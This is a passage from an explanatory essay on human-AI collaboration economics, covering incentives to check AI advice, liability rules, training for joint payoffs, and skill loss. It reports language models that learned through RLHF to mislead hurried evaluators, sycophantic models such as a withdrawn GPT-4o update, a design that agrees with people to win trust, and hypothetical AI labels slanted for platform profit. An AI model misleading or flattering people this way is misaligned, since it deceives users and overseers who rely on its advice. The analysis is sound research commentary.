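The firm could instead charge her for using the AI. A charge equal to a fifth of what she earns per success would lead her to check for 2.2 minutes, but it would reduce her earnings by about a third unless the firm paid the money back another way. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a survey in which 31% of British employees who used generative AI at work paid for it themselves. A monthly subscription wouldn't have the same effect as the firm's charge, because its cost doesn't rise with each project.

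### When AI makes careless work easier

An AI can also raise the cost of motivating people by saving more effort on careless work than on careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who can be careful and always succeed, or be careless and succeed only some of the time. The firm sees the result but not the effort, and it can't fine her. To make careful work worthwhile, it must pay at least this much for a success:

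(cost of careful work − cost of careless work) / (chance that careless work fails)

Suppose a success is worth £20 to the firm and careless work succeeds 75% of the time. Careful work costs the worker £5 of effort and careless work £3, so the firm has to pay her £2/0.25, or £8, for a success to make careful work worthwhile. She gains £3 after subtracting her effort, and the firm keeps £12. Her best alternative to this job is worth £2.50.

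An AI then reduces the cost of careful work to £4.50 and of careless work to £1. The firm would now have to pay £14 for a success and keep only £6. It earns more by accepting careless work for a flat £3.50, which leaves it £11.50 on average. The worker gains only £2.50. The firm and the worker are both worse off than before, although the AI has made both kinds of work easier.

In a case like this, the firm would rather do without the AI, but Fahn and colleagues point out that employers often can't stop people using chatbots. Any one worker gains from using the AI as long as her contract stays the same, but the loss comes when the firm changes the job in response.

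The argument depends on which kind of work the AI makes easier. Fahn and colleagues cite studies in which AI mostly made it easier to reach an acceptable standard. An AI that made careful checking much easier would have the opposite effect. In their model, firms are also more likely to keep jobs that reward careful work when workers have better alternatives, since even careless workers then cost more to hire.

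### Who pays for the harm

When a mistake hurts someone outside the firm, the law helps set the penalty for error, β in Holstein and colleagues' threshold. However, the law may impose that penalty on an employer or the AI's maker instead of the person who decides.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies how to divide damages between an AI's maker and its user, such as a doctor. The AI predicts whether a patient has a disease, and the doctor can make an effort to find out whether treatment would help if the patient has it. If she learns that it wouldn't, she doesn't treat the patient, which also protects patients whom the AI has wrongly diagnosed with the disease.

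Suppose treating a healthy patient does £1,000 of harm, the AI's positive predictions are wrong 10% of the time, and treatment would be useless to half of patients even if they had the disease. Checking with certainty would prevent £50 of harm on average. If an effort of e costs the doctor £50 × e², the best effort for society is one half. She chooses that effort if she pays all the damages and knows how often the AI is wrong. If she thinks the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, her effort falls to a quarter. If she also pays only half the damages, it falls to an eighth.

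Moving liability to the maker reduces the doctor's effort, but it can help by changing how accurate the AI is. In the model, the maker has no competitors and charges users what they think the AI is worth. If users pay all the damages and judge the AI correctly, this price gives the maker the right incentive to improve it. If users overrate how much each improvement helps, the maker spends too much on accuracy. If the maker then has to pay part of the damages, it chooses a lower accuracy, which gives users more reason to check the AI. If users underrate improvements, the maker spends too little on accuracy, and sharing the damages may or may not help.

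Obidzinski and Oytana also consider a rule that makes the maker liable only if the AI falls below a minimum accuracy. Courts would struggle to set this minimum for a fast-changing technology, and the rule couldn't stop makers from spending too much on accuracy. The European Union extended its product liability rules to software in October 2024, but withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025.

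In another model, *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh) finds that making an AI's operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the AI. But people may not be able to keep monitoring a machine that almost never fails. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, describes a fatal crash involving an Uber car with automated driving. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. JOLT Digest argues that the driver took the blame for a badly designed system. Punishing people for inattention won't prevent many accidents if hardly anyone could have stayed attentive.

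### Cheaper ways to get good decisions

To compare a worse AI with the alternatives, suppose again that a reviewer who makes effort e catches a share e of the AI's errors, at a cost of e²/2 pence. The pay in the table is what the platform spends to motivate her.

| | Right labels | Average pay per post |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong on 1%, no reviewer | 99% | None |
| AI wrong on 1%, 5 pence per right label | 99.05% | 4.95 pence |
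| AI wrong on 10%, 5 pence per right label | 95% | 4.75 pence |
| AI wrong on 20%, 5 pence per right label | 100% | 5 pence |
| AI wrong on 1%, hidden test cases | 99.5% | 0.25 pence |

Raising the AI's error rate from 1% to 10% makes the reviewer work ten times as hard but lowers accuracy, because there are many more errors and she still misses half of them. At 20%, she works hard enough to catch every error. This is only possible if she never misses an error when she tries her best. If she missed even one in ten, no increase in the error rate would raise accuracy at this pay.

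Hidden test cases give people a reason to check the AI's advice, as a less accurate AI would, because both make errors common enough to be worth looking for. But the platform already knows the right answers to its tests, so errors that people miss in them do no harm. Tests are therefore the better choice when a platform has many similar cases and can plant believable errors, as in labelling or baggage screening.

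When tests are impractical but the truth comes out later, as with loans, a prize for correcting the AI's errors costs about the same on average. Because of the rising cost that Yin and colleagues describe, paying for every right answer is reasonable only while the AI is still often wrong. None of these payments is worthwhile where people can't outperform the AI even when they try. This seems to have been true of the recruiters, and it was true of the fact-checkers on statements where the AI was confident. Automation is cheaper in such cases.

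The best case for a worse AI therefore applies only under narrow conditions. The decisions must be too rare or varied for tests to work, and their results too slow or unclear for prizes to work. The person must be much better than the AI when she tries, but stop trying when she has a better AI. She must also know that the AI is worse, or she won't work any harder. Even then, a designer could keep the better AI and ask for her own answer before showing its advice.

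## Whether the AI's advice serves the person's own goals

Developers usually train an AI to be accurate, which makes sense if the AI works alone. A person who takes advice also cares how much effort her decisions take, and she may have goals beyond the current case.

### Training an AI for joint results

Bansal and colleagues used their accept-or-solve model to train an AI to maximize the joint payoff, including the person's effort. In their main setting, a right decision adds 1 to the payoff and a wrong one subtracts 1. Solving a case always gives the right answer but subtracts 0.5 for effort, so the person accepts the AI's recommendation whenever its confidence is at least 75%. Otherwise she solves the case herself and nets 0.5, whatever the AI recommended. Raising the AI's chance of being right on a case from 55% to 65% therefore doesn't change her payoff, while raising it from 75% to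 85% adds 0.2 on average.

This can make a less accurate AI the better adviser. Suppose one AI has a 74% chance of being right on each case, so she solves every case herself and nets 0.5 per case. A second AI is right on 90% of one half of the cases and 50% of the other half, or 70% overall. She accepts its advice on the first half, which earns her 0.8 per case, and solves the rest herself, so she averages 0.65. With the second AI she gets 5% of her decisions wrong instead of none, but she is better off because she works half as much.

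Bansal and colleagues trained AIs this way on four sets of real records (two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital) and two artificial sets. They scored the joint payoff in two ways. The first score is based on the probability the AI assigned to the right answer, and by that score the new training raised the payoff in ten of twelve comparisons. The second is based on what each decision earns, which is 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, minus half a unit if the person solved the case. By that score, the new training lowered the payoff on all four sets of real records. On the hospital records, for example, a simple model's payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760 on the first score but fell from 0.800 to 0.765 on the second.

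In one of the credit tasks, the new AI learned to be unsure about every case, so the person had to solve them all herself and netted 0.5. With the ordinary AI, she would have netted about 0.575 by the second score, so the training had removed advice that was helping her. No real people took part, and the researchers assumed that everyone follows the threshold rule.

A later paper, *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), tested AIs with 300 online workers in a game where the worker and the AI had to reach the same goal. An AI trained on a model of what people believe about its intentions did better than one trained only on how people behave. But the workers were coordinating with the AI, not deciding whether to trust its advice.

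*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who keeps her own answer when she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows the AI's advice with a probability equal to how often it agrees with her on the cases where she is confident. So the more often the AI corrects her confident mistakes, the less likely she is to follow it when she needs help.

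They propose training two AIs, one to agree with people where people are confident and the other to be right where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever AI is more confident. The researchers simulated people's decisions on images of everyday objects and dog breeds, using data on how accurate and confident real people were. The simulated people were right 69.1% of the time with an ordinary AI, 70.9% with a single AI trained to improve the joint results of person and AI, and 75.1% with the pair of AIs.

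However, the pair would have been right 82.6% of the time on its own, compared with 69.9% for the ordinary AI. So part of the gain probably comes from a more accurate AI, and letting the pair decide alone would have done better still.

One of the two AIs in the design also learns to agree with confident people even when they are wrong. This does no harm in the model, because confident people ignore the AI there anyway. But a real person might reconsider if the AI disagreed, and she might object to an adviser that agrees with her to win her trust.

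### Building preferences into the advice

In many decisions, one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A developer can train the AI using an assumption about how much worse it is, or train the AI to report plain probabilities and let the person weigh the two mistakes.

Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia does nine units of harm and treating a healthy patient does one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives the standard rule, which is to treat whenever the probability of disease is at least

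harm of needless treatment / (harm of needless treatment + harm of a missed case)

The threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If half of the patients have an 18% chance of pneumonia and the other half have a 2% chance, the doctor should treat only the first half. The average harm is then 0.5 units per patient.

An AI trained with the two kinds of error weighted nine to one would display about 66% for the first group and 16% for the second. The doctor can then treat everyone above 50% without weighing the two kinds of harm herself, which saves her effort and gives the right answer for a typical patient.

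But some patients react badly to the drug. If needless treatment does three units of harm to such a patient, the threshold is 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. Such a patient should get the drug if the chance of pneumonia is 60%, but not if it is 18%. An AI that displays only "treat" gives the doctor the same advice in both cases. If it displays the weighted score, she has to know the weights and do the arithmetic to recover the probability.

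Weighted training can also destroy information. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained AIs to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, treating a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. One method built these weights into the training. The other trained the AI on plain probabilities and adjusted its predictions afterwards. The second method did 7% better on the weighted measure, even though only the first trained the AI for that measure. It improved the final diagnoses less, by about 6% for pneumonia and 2% for collapsed lungs, with no improvement for two other conditions.

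Autor and colleagues explain this by separating what an AI learns from what it then reports. With weights of 99 to 1, the best report is about 92% for a patient whose true chance of pneumonia is 10%, and 99% for one whose chance is 50%. Learning to tell these two patients apart hardly changes the report, so training does little to encourage that learning.

In the worst case, the AI in the earlier example would stop distinguishing the two groups and give everyone a 10% chance. The average harm would then rise from 0.5 to 0.9 units, whether the doctor treated everyone or no one. *Optimal Use of Preferences* proves that plain probabilities are at least as good for every possible decision if weighting weakens the incentive to learn and some further conditions hold. It also shows that some common ways of scaling the weights violate the first condition, so a developer can't assume the result applies.

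The proof assumes that using a probability takes no effort. Suppose instead that it does, and that plain probabilities prevent 0.4 units of harm per patient compared with no AI. Suppose also that advice with built-in weights prevents 0.3 units but takes two fifths as much effort to use.

| | Effort with plain probabilities | Net benefit of plain probabilities | Net benefit of built-in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
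| Doctor with time to think | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Busy doctor | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Overloaded doctor | 0.45 | 0 (ignores them) | 0.12 |

The busy doctor is better off with the less informative advice. The overloaded doctor wouldn't use the plain probabilities at all.

These comparisons assume that a doctor cannot change the display. A hospital could train the AI on plain probabilities and show a recommendation worked out from them, with the probability one click away. This would save most of the effort and still let a doctor depart from the standard weights for an unusual patient. According to the paper, a simple display can often give both benefits. I would add that somebody still has to choose the standard weights, and a doctor in a hurry will rarely question them.

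### Goals that nobody wrote down

People can fairly easily say how much worse one error is than another, but much of what they want from an adviser is harder to state. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's training objective to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts never do, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of what matters.

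Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Law, custom and the worker's reputation fill the gap in the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. They conclude that such gaps in an AI's objective are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have far too many possible answers for anyone to specify a reward for each.

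Specifying only part of a goal causes particular trouble when some parts are easier to measure than others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which a school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. The school may do better paying a fixed salary. Similarly, a platform can easily count how often reviewers accept an AI's labels, but it can't easily measure whether a trainee understands the rules. Training the AI hard to get its labels accepted may therefore make it worse at teaching.

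The AI's provider also has its own goals. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that charging by the amount of text rewards the provider for wordy answers, while a flat subscription rewards it for saving on computation. For example, if someone asks for a summary of medical records, the provider may use a cheaper model without the user noticing.

One proposal is to pay AI providers for results. In an experiment with three older OpenAI models, the best payment scheme left the user 14% better off than paying by length alone. Under this scheme, only short answers were inspected. The provider received $0.47 for a short answer that compared well with a stronger model's answer, and $0.03 for a long answer. The 14% figure assumes that the provider knows the scheme and maximises profit. Paying for results can correct a provider's choice of a cheap model, but it can't account for goals that nobody thought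 to measure.

### Why trust can hide a problem

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's preferred choice in practice. A reviewer who has the final say but never examines a post has only formal authority, so whatever goals the AI's training gave it will determine the labels.

Suppose a right label is worth 5 pence to the reviewer. As in the earlier examples, effort e catches a share e of the wrong labels and costs her e²/2 pence, so her best effort is five times the error rate she expects. The AI makes ordinary mistakes on 5% of posts. On another 5%, it wrongly recommends "keep" because the platform earns money from those posts.

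If she expects only the ordinary mistakes, she chooses an effort of a quarter and misses three quarters of the slanted labels. If she suspects the slant and expects an error rate of 10%, she doubles her effort and misses half. This gains her about 0.03 pence per post. But if she wrongly suspects a slant, the extra checking loses her the same amount.

A reviewer could find reasons to doubt the AI by checking its labels, but this fails if she trusts it too much to begin with. If she thinks the AI is wrong on one post in 1,000, she chooses an effort of 0.005. The AI is actually wrong on one post in ten, but at that effort she finds only one wrong label in 2,000 posts. A reviewer who starts with an effort of 0.25 finds 50 in the same number of posts, twice as many as she expected, and soon learns that something is wrong.

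Hidden test cases would keep both reviewers checking, whatever they believe about the AI. However, a platform that profits from the slanted labels has little reason to pay for tests that expose them. (A designer can also slant advice openly to make people search harder, but that works because they know about the slant.)

### How low-effort ratings shape the advice

People's effort also affects what an AI learns. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict how they would rate an answer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings while keeping its behavior fairly close to the original.

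*Optimal Use of Preferences* analyses a version of the training that multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/t) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's rating, and t is smaller when the training pushes harder for high ratings. The paper splits the rating into true quality and a feature that raters reward by mistake.

The following example links that mistake to effort. Suppose a rater who makes effort e gives an answer a rating of

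e × correctness + (1 − e) × appearance

A correct but hesitant answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.4 for appearance, while a wrong but polished one scores 0 and 0.9. The model originally gives each answer half the time, and t is 0.1.

With an effort of one half, the correct answer gets the higher rating (0.70 against 0.45), and training reduces the share of wrong answers to about 8%. With an effort of one fifth, the polished answer gets the higher rating (0.72 against 0.52), and training raises the share of wrong answers to about 88%. Training harder on careless ratings makes the result worse, since gentler training, with t at 1, would raise the share only to 55%.

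*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with real evaluators. The evaluators had roughly three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. Those models were much weaker than current ones, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

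Training an AI on ordinary users' ratings can make it more likely to flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

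Low effort only partly explains why people accept advice that doesn't serve their goals. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, talking to a flattering AI about a personal conflict made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A rater who enjoys agreement may still prefer the flattering answer after thinking hard, so paying her to think harder wouldn't necessarily help.

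Even when answers can be marked right or wrong, paying raters more may not be enough, since the bonus in the *Human-AI Complementarity* study made no clear difference to their accuracy. Developers could instead include polished wrong answers among those that raters judge and reward the raters who catch them, just as a platform can pay reviewers for improving on the AI. This would address carelessness but not raters' preference for answers that flatter them.

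### When saving effort costs skill

Advice can help a person in every case and still leave her worse off over time. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* models this by adding together a worker's skill, her effort and the AI's assistance. Output rises with the total, but each addition raises it by less than the one before. A short-sighted worker stops when more effort is no longer worthwhile, so better AI replaces her effort one for one. But she also gains skill through effort, and her skill fades without it.

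For example, suppose the first 10 units of skill, effort and assistance combined each add 1 to output, and each further unit adds 0.5. Effort costs 0.8 per unit. Skilled workers have 20 units of skill and unskilled workers have none. Each year, a quarter of skilled workers lose their skill, and an unskilled worker has a 5% chance of becoming skilled, plus 5 percentage points for each unit of effort. The table shows the long-run results.

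| AI assistance | Effort of unskilled workers | Share of skilled workers | Average output | Average output minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 69% | 13.4 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 55% | 14.1 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 17% | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 20 | 0 | 17% | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Raising assistance from 5 to 10 units lowers output below what workers produced without AI, because so few of them become skilled. Even then, workers are better off than without AI once their effort is taken into account. At 20 units, the AI more than makes up for the lost skill. The paper proves that such a dip in output occurs when skill fades fast enough and depends more strongly on effort than output depends on the AI.

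The paper also considers that more skilled people may be better at spotting unreliable output, so they keep making an effort and become more skilled still, while others fall behind. In the long run, workers can split into a skilled group and an unskilled one.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment on learning with AI. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics, some with access to GPT-4. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other was a tutor that gave hints instead of answers and used solutions and advice from teachers. The students then took an exam without AI.

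| | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary version often asked it for the answer, and they didn't think they had learned less. The tutor largely removed the harm, but its huge advantage in practice didn't carry over to the exam. The two versions differed in accuracy as well as hints, since the tutor had the right solutions and the ordinary version made many mistakes. Because the exam came soon after the practice, the experiment shows that students learned less at the time, not that they lost existing skills.

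Adults learning at work may face the same problem. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding. Developers kept their skills if they asked the AI about concepts or adapted its suggestions by hand, but not if they handed the work over to it.

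### When saving effort is the goal

An AI need not always make people work. Most people who use a calculator don't want to practise long division, and a reviewer near the end of her shift may reasonably want to finish and go home. If a skill is useful only for a task that a reliable AI will keep doing, losing it does her little harm. An AI tutor that insisted on giving her hints instead of answers would be following someone else's view of what she should want.

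Suppose the trainee who took the labelling job to learn the rules would have to work out the labels for 400 posts herself to qualify for a job that pays £1 an hour more. If she values the effort at 5 pence per post, the total is £20, which she would earn back in 20 hours at the new job. But if she plans to leave the industry next week, she should accept the AI's labels. The platform records the same clicks whatever her plans are, so its operators can't tell which kind of advice would suit her unless they ask.

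Asking only partly solves the problem, because people may not know what they are giving up. The students in the mathematics experiment didn't notice that they were learning less, and in Yu and colleagues' studies, people who started with AI went on choosing it more often for easy tasks. An occasional exercise without the AI would show the trainee how much she has learned. She could then decide whether to see the AI's label straight away or judge the post herself first, and change that decision as her plans change.
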